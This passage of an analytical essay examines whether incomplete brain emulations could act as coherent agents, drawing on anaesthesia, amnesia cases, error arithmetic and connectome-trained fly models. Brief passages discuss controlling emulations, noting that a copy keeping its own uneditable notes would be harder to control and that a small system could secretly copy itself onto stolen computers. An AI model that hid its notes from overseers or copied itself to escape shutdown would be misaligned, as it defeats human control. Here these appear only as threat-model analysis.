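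*CPR-Induced Consciousness during Ventricular Fibrillation* summarises a 2009 report about a 62-year-old man who reached for his breathing tube. He stopped after staff told him that the chest compressions were keeping him alive, and he could give a thumbs-up on request. He apparently changed his behaviour because he had learned about its consequences, which is close to what a devaluation test measures. So goal-directed control can survive a severe global disturbance, at least briefly and when other people supply the information.

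### How narrow is the range?

One could conclude from anaesthesia that agency requires the brain's global settings to stay within a narrow range, so that most errors would destroy it. In MIT News' *Study reveals how anesthesia drug induces unconsciousness*, the neuroscientist Earl Miller says propofol disrupts the mechanisms that keep the brain in a "narrow operating range". A mathematical model in *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus* fits this idea, because raising the propofol dose shrank the range of other settings at which its waking state was stable.

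But doctors chose anaesthetics because they suppress behaviour. Phencyclidine (PCP) worked as an anaesthetic in the 1950s, but its maker withdrew it from human use in 1965 because too many patients woke up agitated and delirious. Other drugs that act throughout the brain, such as caffeine, antidepressants and amphetamines, usually leave people able to pursue goals, and they aren't used as anaesthetics. If one looked at all the drugs that affect the brain, agency would seem much more robust than it does under anaesthesia.

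An emulation may still function worse than a person on any one of these drugs, because many of its settings could be wrong at once. Suppose it has 20 global settings, each with a 90% chance of being close enough. If the errors are independent and one bad setting is enough to make an emulation fail, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of emulations would work. This estimate is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since errors can compensate for one another, as they did in the crab circuits.

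### Could one correction wake an inert emulation?

The other possible conclusion is that an inert emulation may need only one adjustment to become an agent. The effects of thalamic stimulation support this, as do cases of people who recovered their initiative on dopamine drugs. Flumazenil is an even simpler example. It can wake someone sedated with midazolam within a minute or two by blocking the receptor site where midazolam acts.

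These examples are also a biased sample, since doctors choose anaesthetics and sedatives partly because their effects wear off. Someone sedated with midazolam has a working brain with one known fault, so removing that fault is enough for recovery. An emulation might have dozens of faults that its builders don't know about.

People with severe brain injuries may be a better comparison, and single corrections seldom work for them. The drug zolpidem temporarily restores speech or movement in a few people who have been unresponsive for months. In 2014 John Whyte and colleagues tested it in 84 people with long-lasting disorders of consciousness, and 4 of them (about 5%) clearly responded. For those four, one chemical change was enough to reveal hidden abilities.

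Even a low success rate would give only limited reassurance about emulations. A doctor can cautiously try a few drugs on a patient, one at a time, but the builders of an emulation could save its state, change a setting, observe the result, and restart from the saved copy thousands of times. If one global setting was wrong, they would probably find it. If ten settings were wrong and each had ten plausible values, there would be ten billion combinations, far too many to try blindly with a program the size of a human brain.

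The builders would have some guidance, however, because partial corrections often produce visible improvement. Volunteers given intermediate doses of propofol had intermediate PCI scores and responded to prodding, and an emulation halfway to waking might show the same signs. The builders could then work by gradual adjustment instead of having to find every correction at once. Neural inertia could hide some of the improvement, and the search might stop at a state like delirium, in which the emulation was active and could answer questions but lost track of its plans within a minute.

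## Missing learning and slow chemistry: how long behaviour stays coherent

An emulation could lose track of its plans within a minute even if it was fully awake. If its builders copied the fast electrical signals between neurons but left out the slower chemistry and the lasting changes in synapses, the emulation might behave almost exactly like the original for the first few seconds. But ten minutes into a conversation, it would not remember how the conversation began.

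### From seconds to days

The brain keeps traces of what has happened to it in many ways, and they last for very different lengths of time.

| Timescale | What the copy might lack | What it might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Brief changes in a synapse's strength after use | Some working memory |
| Minutes | The first lasting changes in synapses, and slow effects of neuromodulators | Memory of what just happened, and shifts in alertness or mood |
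| Hours | New proteins, and chemical traces of earlier events | Stable memories, and links between events hours apart |
| Days | Growth and loss of synapses, and retuning of whole cells | New skills and concepts |

Working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind at once, may depend partly on neurons continuing to fire, which the copy's neurons would do. But in 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that brief changes in synapses can hold this information while the neurons are mostly quiet. If they are right, builders would need to include these changes for the copy to behave coherently for even a few seconds. Including them should be fairly easy, since simple equations describe these changes well.

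The slower processes are harder to include. Steven Byrnes has collected examples of them to argue that emulating a brain without understanding it would be extremely difficult. In one example, an animal tries a new food, feels sick a few hours later, and avoids the taste from then on, so its brain must keep some trace of the taste for hours. In 2015 Chinnakkaruppan Adaikkan and Kobi Rosenblum described a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, which helps process taste. A new taste sets off two chemical changes there within about half an hour. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. Nausea signals that arrive in that time presumably create the aversion.

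An emulation could manage without new taste aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar traces help people think. It seems easier to use an idea you had in mind three hours ago than one you last thought about yesterday. A scientist who spends all day on one problem may rely on this heavily.

Byrnes also gives receptors as an example. Some receptors open a channel as soon as a transmitter reaches them, and the effect usually ends within a fraction of a second. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but these reactions can make the cell more excitable for minutes, change how readily its synapses change strength, or switch genes on for hours. All of dopamine's known receptors are metabotropic, so a model with only fast receptors could not represent dopamine's effects.

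Slow chemistry also makes the fast signals harder to measure. If a neuron responds strongly soon after a meal and weakly five hours later, someone who ignores the meal will think the recordings contradict each other. Averaging them would produce a model neuron that is wrong at both times. A model that ignores everything slow may therefore be unable to get the fast signals completely right.

### A person for 30 seconds

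The 2026 essay that argues against emulation research discusses a proposal to deliberately leave out the slow processes. The proposal's supporters hope that fast electrical signals do all the important computing. If so, they could have a useful copy of a human brain without revealing how brains learn, knowledge that AI developers might exploit.

The essay's reply is that an electrical-only copy might be accurate over one second or 30 seconds, but not over ten minutes, let alone ten hours. It could not form lasting memories or new concepts. The essay suggests that a "one-minute human" would be about as useful as a modern language model, which we already have. The durations are guesses, and the essay notes that it could be wrong and that such a copy might turn out to be easy to build and useful.

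Over time, the copy could forget, because new information pushes the old out of working memory. Forgetting alone might leave it sensible indefinitely, like someone who keeps losing the thread of a conversation. The copy could also drift, and might gradually stop making sense, because it lacks the slow processes that would have calmed it down, tired it out or shifted its attention.

Like the essay, Byrnes has a low opinion of short-lived copies, but he judges them by whether they could make original discoveries. A snapshot of a cortex contains what the person knows but would reveal little about how they work out something new.

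This is a good test, but a copy that cannot learn might still pass it. People sometimes solve an unfamiliar puzzle in 20 seconds, and a copy might do the same. But most important discoveries take much longer, because each step depends on the ones before it. Byrnes's test also becomes harder to pass as other AI systems do more original work, since a copy would have to discover things that they could not.

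### Could many short-lived copies work together?

A commenter on the essay suggests getting around the time limit by saving the emulation in a fresh state, running it for 30 seconds on a small part of a problem, and giving the next part to another fresh copy. The commenter compares this to HCH, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

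Such a team could do a lot of thinking. If each copy splits its question in two and passes each half to a new copy, ten layers contain 1,023 copies. At 30 seconds each, that adds up to about eight and a half hours of work.

But each copy can take in very little. People read about 240 words a minute, so a copy that only read could finish about 120 words. If it also had to think and write an answer, its instructions would need to be much shorter. Some tasks, such as checking a long calculation, can be divided into pieces this small. Learning an unfamiliar branch of mathematics probably can't be, because each fresh copy would have to look up what a student with months of practice recognises immediately.

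The essay's author was doubtful too, and asked whether 30-second humans could achieve anything decisive within five years and why they would do better than existing AI, which can run for much longer.

### What H.M. could do

People with severe amnesia provide the best evidence on how well someone can think when new memories do not last. The most famous is Henry Molaison, known for most of his life as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that afterwards he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds but could not turn it into lasting memories. The match with the essay's 30 seconds is a coincidence.

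H.M. could remember information for longer if he concentrated. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he kept it in mind for 15 minutes by working out sums that connected the digits. Soon after his attention shifted, he forgot both the number and the request. The review *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* reports that H.M. could repeat a list of digits if it was short enough and nobody distracted him. However, some people with amnesia have trouble with certain spatial tasks even over short periods.

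*Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies. His intelligence evidently survived decades without new memories, which is some evidence that forgetting does not by itself lead to drift.

He had much more trouble with anything he had to build up over time. In a follow-up 14 years after the operation, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found that he could learn a simple maze only if its sequence of turns was short enough to fit into his immediate memory, and even then he learned extremely slowly.

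But H.M. enjoyed crosswords all his life. Crosswords suit someone with his condition because each clue takes only a moment and the grid shows what he has already done. Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues (2004), in *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M.*, used crosswords to test whether he could learn new facts, and concluded that he could, at least temporarily, if he could connect a fact to something he had known before the operation.

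### Clive Wearing's diary

Writing things down does not always help. Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985 and could afterwards remember only the last few seconds. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes the diary he kept. Every few minutes Wearing wrote that he was now awake for the first time, and then crossed out or denied the earlier entries. He recognised his own handwriting but did not believe what it said. He filled hundreds of pages this way without learning anything from them.

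He could still do difficult things that took only a moment or had a structure to guide him. When he mentioned the number of different orders in which you can ring eight bells, he immediately multiplied it out to "forty thousand" (the exact answer is 40,320). He could also sight-read, improvise at the piano and conduct a choir with great skill. His wife Deborah said the momentum of the music carried him from bar to bar, and he was lost again when it stopped. He needed someone to put the music in front of him and get him started.

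Over the years he also picked up routines. He could walk to the dining room of his home and find the cups and milk to make coffee, although he could not say where they were. If he stopped on the way to think about where he was going, he got lost. Sacks thought he would be hopelessly lost if he went out alone.

Wearing did keep wanting the same thing, though. When Deborah left after a visit, he would telephone and beg her to come, and she would get home 10 or 15 minutes later to several of these messages on her answering machine. He presumably did not remember the earlier calls, but he missed her afresh each time. A copy without new memories could keep returning to one aim for years if the original cared about it enough, but it would have much more difficulty remembering what it had already tried.

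Wearing's injuries went beyond the regions H.M. lost and probably included some frontal damage, so memory loss alone may not explain all his difficulties.

### Living by the calendar

Other people with severe amnesia manage far better. A man known as A.V. lost most of both hippocampi to the same kind of infection when he was 20. About a decade later, his IQ was 115, but he scored only 42 on a test of delayed memory, where the average is 100. This gap was larger than H.M.'s. Yet A.V. lived alone, worked about 30 hours a week at two jobs, and drove around his home area without a map.

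He relied heavily on his smartphone. Over 100 days, he checked it an average of 103 times a day and opened his calendar about 84 times. He used alerts to know what was coming up and when to start. Most of his text messages were to or from his mother, who reviewed the calendar with him, dealt with conflicts and made sure he had healthy food in the house. In the early years he had needed constant supervision.

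*Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (2008) describes another success, Angie, a woman with an IQ of 126 and a memory score of 49. She had been a special education teacher before a car crash in 1985 left her with amnesia. The magazine Undark reports that she lost her job, friends and fiancé, then gradually built a new life in another town and went back to graduate school.

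These cases are unusual, which is why researchers wrote about them. A.V. also had important help from other people, so his success does not show how he would have managed with a phone alone. A physiotherapist who lost her memory at 25 did less well. She could still demonstrate several techniques, but she could not adapt them to how a patient responded or plan a course of treatment. However, she had also lost much of her professional knowledge, which a copy would keep.

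### How similar is an emulation to someone with amnesia?

A copy with frozen synapses would be at a large disadvantage to these people, who can still learn skills. *The Nature of Amnesia* reports that H.M. got better over three days at tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. A.V. improved at the same task and taught himself to use four different phones. A frozen copy would not improve with practice unless its builders added a learning rule, as the fly's modellers did for odours.

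The patients also kept most of their slow chemistry. Their injuries did affect some bodily feelings, and H.M. was so poor at noticing hunger that he would eat a second dinner soon after the first. But neuromodulators and other slow processes still operated in the rest of their brains. We can therefore learn about forgetting from amnesia, but almost nothing about drift. A copy that also lacked the chemistry might start behaving strangely long before its notes became inadequate.

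The copy would be better off in other ways. H.M. and Wearing had lost many memories from before their illness, but a frozen copy could keep everything the original knew on the day of the scan. It would also have an intact hippocampus, which might help with the short spatial tasks that some patients find hard.

### How errors add up

Suppose the copy works in stretches of 30 seconds, and each has some chance *p* of staying on track. It might go off track by misreading a note, forgetting a condition or repeating a step. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting through *n* stretches is

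P(success) = pⁿ

An hour contains 120 stretches and an eight-hour day contains 960.

| Chance that each stretch stays on track | One hour | Eight-hour day | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30% | 0.006% | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 89% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 62% |

A copy that looks almost perfect in a 30-second test could therefore be useless for a day's work. The tester would also find it hard to tell the rows apart, since a copy that fails once in 1,000 stretches will usually pass 100 consecutive tests. Rare failures also add up across the team of 1,023 copies. If each copy is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, the team succeeds only about 36% of the time.

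People make small mistakes constantly, however, and still finish their work, because they notice most of them. Let *e* be the chance of going off track in each stretch, and let *r* be the chance, once off track, of getting back in the next one. Over a long period, the share of time on track is

r / (r + e)

If *e* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.2, the copy takes an average of two and a half minutes to recover from an error and is on track about 95% of the time. Without correction, it had only a 30% chance of staying on track for an hour at the same error rate.

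Some errors cannot be undone, such as sending a message to the wrong person. If one error in 20 is irreversible, the copy has about a 63% chance of getting through an eight-hour day without making an irreversible error. For long tasks, the rate of irreversible errors matters far more than the total number of errors.

### What notes can replace

A person has to notice an error before correcting it, and someone with no memory of the plan cannot do that unaided. A written plan gives the copy something to compare its situation with. A.V.'s calendar did this for him, and his mother caught some errors he would have missed.

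AI agents can pursue long tasks without any lasting change inside them. A language model's weights, which play roughly the part of its synapses, normally stay fixed while it works. An agent built on such a model keeps its plans and results in text and rereads them later. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that AI agents' success rates on software tasks roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people were better at recovering from mistakes. Agents have improved enormously since then, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

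A frozen human copy would probably benefit less from its notes than a language model does. A language model can take in many thousands of words at once, while a copy would read at a human pace and might forget the first page before it reached the third. Working on software also provides quick feedback, because a program with a mistake often fails when someone runs it. A copy trying to win someone's trust over several months would get much less of this feedback.

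Restarting the copy from the same saved state every 30 seconds would prevent drift from building up inside it. But each new copy would have the same blind spots. If one misunderstood an instruction, the next would probably misunderstand it the same way, so asking ten copies to check one another would help less than asking ten different people. A mistake in the notes could also last indefinitely, because each new copy would have no memory that contradicted it.

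The copy would also be easy to control. Anyone who could edit its notes could change what it thought it was doing, and it would not remember the original notes. It would be much harder to control if it could write its own notes and keep them where nobody else could edit them.

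## Training an incomplete emulation until it works

If an emulation is at first silent, seizing or forgetful, its builders can adjust it and run it again, and machine learning gives them an efficient way to do so. Developers who have paid for a brain scan will fix the copy if they can, so any argument that partial emulations will be too broken to do harm has to account for these repairs.

### Fixing the wiring and learning the rest

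A connectome does not show how quickly each neuron responds, how easily it becomes active, or how strong one synapse is. Builders can leave these settings as unknowns, start with guesses, run the model and measure how badly it does. This measure of error is the loss, *L*. For every unknown setting θ, the computer works out how much *L* would change if θ rose slightly, then moves θ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

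θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here η sets the step size. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times. Training changes how the network behaves but does not add connections that are missing from the map.

Training is far more efficient than trying settings blindly because it works out which way to adjust every setting at once. In a fly connectome experiment described below, researchers trained more than 25 million settings together.

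The loss can measure how well the model performs a task, how closely its activity matches recordings from a living brain, or how closely its behaviour matches the animal's. Recordings reveal the most about the brain's internal activity, but they will be scarce for a large brain. Tasks and behaviour are easier to score, but many different internal mechanisms can produce the same score.

### A fly's visual system that learned to see motion

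The standard example comes from Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. A forerunner, *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (2018), had trained a network based on the fly's visual wiring to track objects in videos. The 2024 model covers 64 types of cell, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage *V* follows

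τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + (light input) + sum over partners of s × a × n × max(0, V_partner)

The number of synapses *n* comes from the connectome, and the sign *s* comes from evidence about each cell type's transmitters and receptors. Training has to find the response time τ, the resting voltage V₀ and the strength *a* of a single synapse. Cells of the same type share these values, so only 734 settings are unknown. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million.

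The researchers gave the model film clips as input, and a small second network used the model's activity to estimate how each part of the image was moving. The second network received activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers trained 50 versions without recordings from real neurons.

They then compared the results with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker, and the median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The models also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion while the cells that send them signals do not. Both the wiring and the training mattered. Models with the right wiring but random settings predicted the direction of motion poorly, and so did trained models built only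 from data on which types of cell connect to which.

Training recovered much of how the real circuit works, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to fill gaps in an emulation. But this circuit is known to detect motion, and it is much less clear what task to train an emulated human prefrontal cortex on.

Training also produced some models with the wrong motion preferences. In a living fly, T4c cells respond to upward motion. Trained models whose T4c cells shared this preference had an average error of 5.297, compared with 5.316 for those that preferred downward motion and 5.357 for those with no preference. The average error was therefore only 0.4% larger when this important cell type had the opposite preference, a difference that a developer looking only at the score would hardly notice. *FlyHack* (2026) examines how much conclusions about this model's mechanisms depend on which trained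 version is tested and how, and apparently both matter.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when training is likely to find the right mechanism. They built small artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the original's wiring but not the strengths of its connections. The typical correlation between a neuron's responses in the copy and in the original was 0.85 when the originals had 10% of all possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. This is encouraging because real brains have far fewer than 10% of all possible connections, but the copies started with a perfect map of the wiring.

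### A fly brain trained to walk

In February 2026, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* introduced FlyGM, which uses the connectome of an entire adult fly brain to control a simulated body. Each neuron has a state of 32 numbers instead of a voltage, plus a trained description of its own properties. Signals pass between neurons in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and one small trained network, shared by all the neurons, turns each neuron's input into its next state. Other trained networks connect the brain to the body's senses and its 59 controls.

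FlyGM first learned to imitate an expert, an ordinary neural network that could already walk like a real fly. The loss measured how far FlyGM's actions differed from the expert's in the same situation. FlyGM then practised in the simulated world, while a program strengthened whatever led to more reward. FlyGM learned to start walking, walk straight, turn and fly.

The researchers put other networks through the same training and measured how far the body's heading strayed from the intended one.

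| Network | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in a sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome with synapse counts and signs | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Connectome with all connections equal | 4.9° | 11.0° |
| Rewired connectome, all connections equal | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the wiring, because they differ only in which neurons connect. The real wiring reduced the error by 37% in straight walking and 19% in the sharp turn. The wiring therefore helped, but the rewired fly could also walk, so most of the ability came from the training.

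Training also made up for errors that should have been serious. FlyGM treats the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, while Minnick and colleagues' untrained fly model treats it as inhibitory. The version of FlyGM with equal connections has no inhibitory connections. Both versions walked well because training found settings that worked with the signs (excitatory or inhibitory) of their connections.

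The "digital sphinx", the worm connectome in a fly's body, shows how little the brain may need to contribute. Brunton and colleagues connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random and never changed the worm's connections. They trained only a separate network that turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements. They argue that a random network could have replaced the worm's brain. A reviewer pointed out that they had not tried this, and another suggested that the worm's natural rhythms might have helped.

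### Does the real wiring make training easier?

If a brain's wiring makes training much easier, developers have a reason to start from a partial emulation instead of an ordinary network. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, partly because fair comparisons are hard to make.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) retrained Lappalainen and colleagues' model and a random network with the same number of connections. When both started from settings already trained on the real wiring, the loss after five training steps was 0.51 for the real wiring and 0.70 for the random wiring. The difference disappeared when both started from the same random settings. Dhiman stopped after ten steps, so the result doesn't show which network would have been better in the end.

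A subtler bias arises when modellers adjust unknown settings until the real wiring works, then give the same settings to a shuffled network. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculates how large this bias can be. Suppose the wiring makes no difference on average, scores vary across settings with a standard deviation σ, and the two networks' scores have a correlation ρ. If modellers keep only the settings at which the real wiring passes some threshold, its apparent advantage is

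σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

where λ grows as fewer settings pass. If one setting in ten passes, λ is about 1.75. With a σ of 10 points and a ρ of 0.5, the real wiring appears to be almost 9 points better even though it isn't better at all.

Liu tested this in a model of the fly's mushroom body. The model was more accurate by 0.09 with one part of the real wiring than with a shuffled version of it, even when Liu tuned each network separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from living flies, the model with the real wiring was less accurate by 0.09. At the most realistic value of one setting, it could not learn the task at all. Other results held in every comparison, including the finding that separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improve learning.

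Developers who tune an emulation until it works may end up with settings that no living brain has. This matters much more if they want to predict what the emulation will do outside their tests than if they only want a capable machine.

### Copying a mouse from its behaviour

Some researchers would rely on training even more heavily. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a way to get software that is aligned with humans simply by being based on human brains. One group at the workshop proposed "lo-fi" uploading, starting with a mouse. According to the Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4*, researchers would record on video and audio everything the mouse experiences in its life. They would then train an artificial network to act as the mouse did, use a scan of the mouse's connectome to constrain the network, and check that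 this virtual twin is functionally equivalent to the animal. The group hoped to do this without fully understanding how the brain works.

A recording of behaviour contains little information compared with a brain. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons and a two-year life lasts about 63 million seconds, so even a recording of its whole life would provide less than one second of behaviour per neuron. The connectome would have to supply most of the detail. Without it, the virtual twin would be a simulation of the mouse, not an emulation.

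The neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut has recorded rodents behaving naturally for weeks at a time to build such models. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Mitelut proposes a "Turing test for agency" to check whether a model reproduces an animal's natural behaviour accurately enough. A model that passed might still fail an outcome devaluation test. A mouse's favourite food rarely becomes disgusting all of a sudden in ordinary life, so the training data would contain little about how the mouse responds when it does.

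Much larger projects now train networks on brain activity itself. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the method behind language models will also work for brains. In 2026, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such "foundation models" of human or mouse brains.

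Neuroscientists disagree about what these models will teach them. In November 2026, Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Ila Fiete of the McGovern Institute sees some promise in early studies that combine training with knowledge of the circuits. But these models are far from being agents. They predict how a brain would respond to a picture or a sound, and someone would still have to connect those predictions to a body or a computer before the models could do anything.

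### Throwing away the failures

Developers will test their emulations and keep the ones that function, so even if most partial emulations don't work, the ones in use will not be typical. Developers will discard or repair silent emulations and those in seizure first, because these failures will be the easiest to spot.

A low success rate gives little protection against this kind of selection. If a fraction *q* of copies work, the chance that at least one of *N* works is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If 2.2% of copies worked, as in Prinz and colleagues' simulated stomach circuits, a developer would need 135 attempts for a 95% chance of success. Training usually finds working settings much faster than random attempts.

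Cost would slow the training of a human brain emulation but probably not stop it. A 2026 forum assessment of whether emulation will matter for AI estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. In a recent study of a simulated robot dog, each training run took 206 million steps of practice. At 50 steps a second, a human emulation would need about 48 days to practice that much, which would cost around $46 million at $40,000 an hour. Calculating how to change the emulation's settings would multiply that cost, but a large AI company could afford it.

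Training can also fail. A network of spiking neurons without the fly's wiring, trained to imitate the same expert as FlyGM, earned an average reward of about 35, compared with 334 for FlyGM, and never walked stably. This was only one design, but other emulations that use spiking neurons may have similar trouble, because a spike is all-or-nothing and training has to approximate the gradient.

Selection also removes only the faults that developers' tests reveal. Developers would quickly notice a seizure but might not notice that a copy loses its plan once an hour. Selection therefore makes obvious incoherence unlikely in the copies people use, but it doesn't guarantee the reliability that long projects require.

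### Competence without human likeness

The 2026 essay against emulation research accepts that training could fill the gaps in partial emulations but argues that this makes them more dangerous. There are many ways to do a job and only some are human, so training is more likely to find some other method that works than the one the brain uses. Developers can also measure how useful an emulation is more easily than how human it is. The essay describes a hypothetical copy that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because its builders could not copy the brain's learning rule and trained an artificial one instead.

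The fly studies support part of this. FlyGM walked with the wrong signs on its synapses, and Lappalainen and colleagues' models could detect motion with a key cell reversed. But among the 50 trained visual models, those that did better at the task also tended to have more realistic motion-detecting cells (correlation 0.60). When the wiring is accurate and the task is close to what the circuit evolved to do, training a copy until it works probably makes it more like the original. The essay's worry applies more strongly when developers train a copy with large gaps to do office work.

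### Where would its goals come from?

Competence at a trained task also falls short of open-ended agency. FlyGM receives 741 standard measurements of its body and surroundings, and 455 of them describe the path the body is supposed to follow. It corrects its steps but doesn't choose where to go. The reward exists only in the training program, so the trained fly would keep following the path even if doing so no longer had any value, which psychologists would call a habit.

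Brain wiring can also serve purposes that have nothing to do with the animal. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) took the connectome of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and gave every connection a random strength. They trained it to add whole numbers with sums up to 100, and it got 93% of new sums right, compared with 68% for rewired versions. They separately trained the same wiring to match short descriptions to touches and movements of the fly's legs. It chose correctly in 62% of cases on average, compared with 44% for rewired versions and 17% for guessing.

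A network trained to add numbers does not seek sugar or avoid predators. Any goal one might attribute to it comes from the people who trained it. Similarly, a trained emulation's aims might reflect its training more than the person whose brain was scanned, especially if its builders trained most of its settings from scratch.

A nearly complete human copy, by contrast, might already contain the person's plans and the circuits for pursuing them, and need only enough training to become active, much as some people with akinetic mutism recover their abilities on a dopamine drug. Its agency would then come mostly from the brain rather than the training. The fly studies provide very little evidence about this possibility, because they began with wiring that contained no usable record of what the fly had learned. Nobody has yet trained an only slightly broken copy that had an original's memories.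 We would learn more from that experiment than from any other about whether the feared kind of emulation is likely.

### Reusing parts of a copy that does nothing

The essay's main concern is that AI companies would reuse parts of an emulation in their own systems. This concern applies as much to an inert copy as to an active one, so evidence from seizures or amnesia does not reduce it. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding and hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

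Small examples of reuse already exist. *FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, 2026) used a single statistic from the fly connectome, which compares the complexity of the pathways running up to the brain with that of the pathways running down. This statistic guided how a simulated robot dog divided its limited communication between its legs and a central controller. The dog scored 0.88 for following commands when it could send only about a fifth of the usual messages, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 with unlimited messages. A more generic system with a similar limit scored 0.44 on one set of commands and 0.77 on another.

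It is hard to say how much of this success came from the fly. The statistic set the split of the dog's messages at 55% in one direction and 45% in the other, and an engineer who had never seen a connectome might have tried an even split. Cho and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness. They chose some of their settings while developing the method, and if they chose them by watching how the real wiring performed, Liu's bias would favour that wiring. Their language task also used only 100 words, so beating a rewired fly brain at it does not show that the real wiring would improve a modern language model.

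The essay itself says that AI seems to have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to how little of the brain neuroscience has managed to copy. That may be right, but it means most of the evidence for large benefits from copying brain parts is still to come. AI developers may not even need an emulation to get those benefits. *WBE and DRL*, an essay by Gwern, suggests training ordinary networks to imitate recordings of many people's brain activity or eye movements. It argues that this could plausibly produce human-level AI long before anyone emulates a whole brain, but acknowledges that such methods don't necessarily beat standard ones yet.

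### Could a brain-derived system compete?

According to the forum assessment, emulations may be unable to compete with purpose-built AI, largely because of their cost. An emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour and run at most five times as fast as a human, so the same amount of thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as it would from a senior professional. The 20,000 chips it needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. In its forecast, human emulation also arrives after AI that matches human abilities. If so, developers would have little commercial reason to spend months repairing a damaged emulation.

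These estimates are rough and assume a fairly detailed simulation of every neuron. A developer could train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, which might enormously reduce the computation needed. The assessment says this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but expresses much less confidence about months or years, because someone would have to run the computationally demanding original long enough to generate the training data.

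A single capable emulation could hurt people even if it cost too much to be competitive. But its size would make it easier to contain. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips could not secretly copy itself onto a few stolen computers, and its owners could stop it by cutting off the power to one building. A small, cheap system trained on parts of a brain might not be so easy to contain. But it would have much more in common with other AI than with a damaged brain, so evidence from lesions and seizures would be a poor guide to what it could do.
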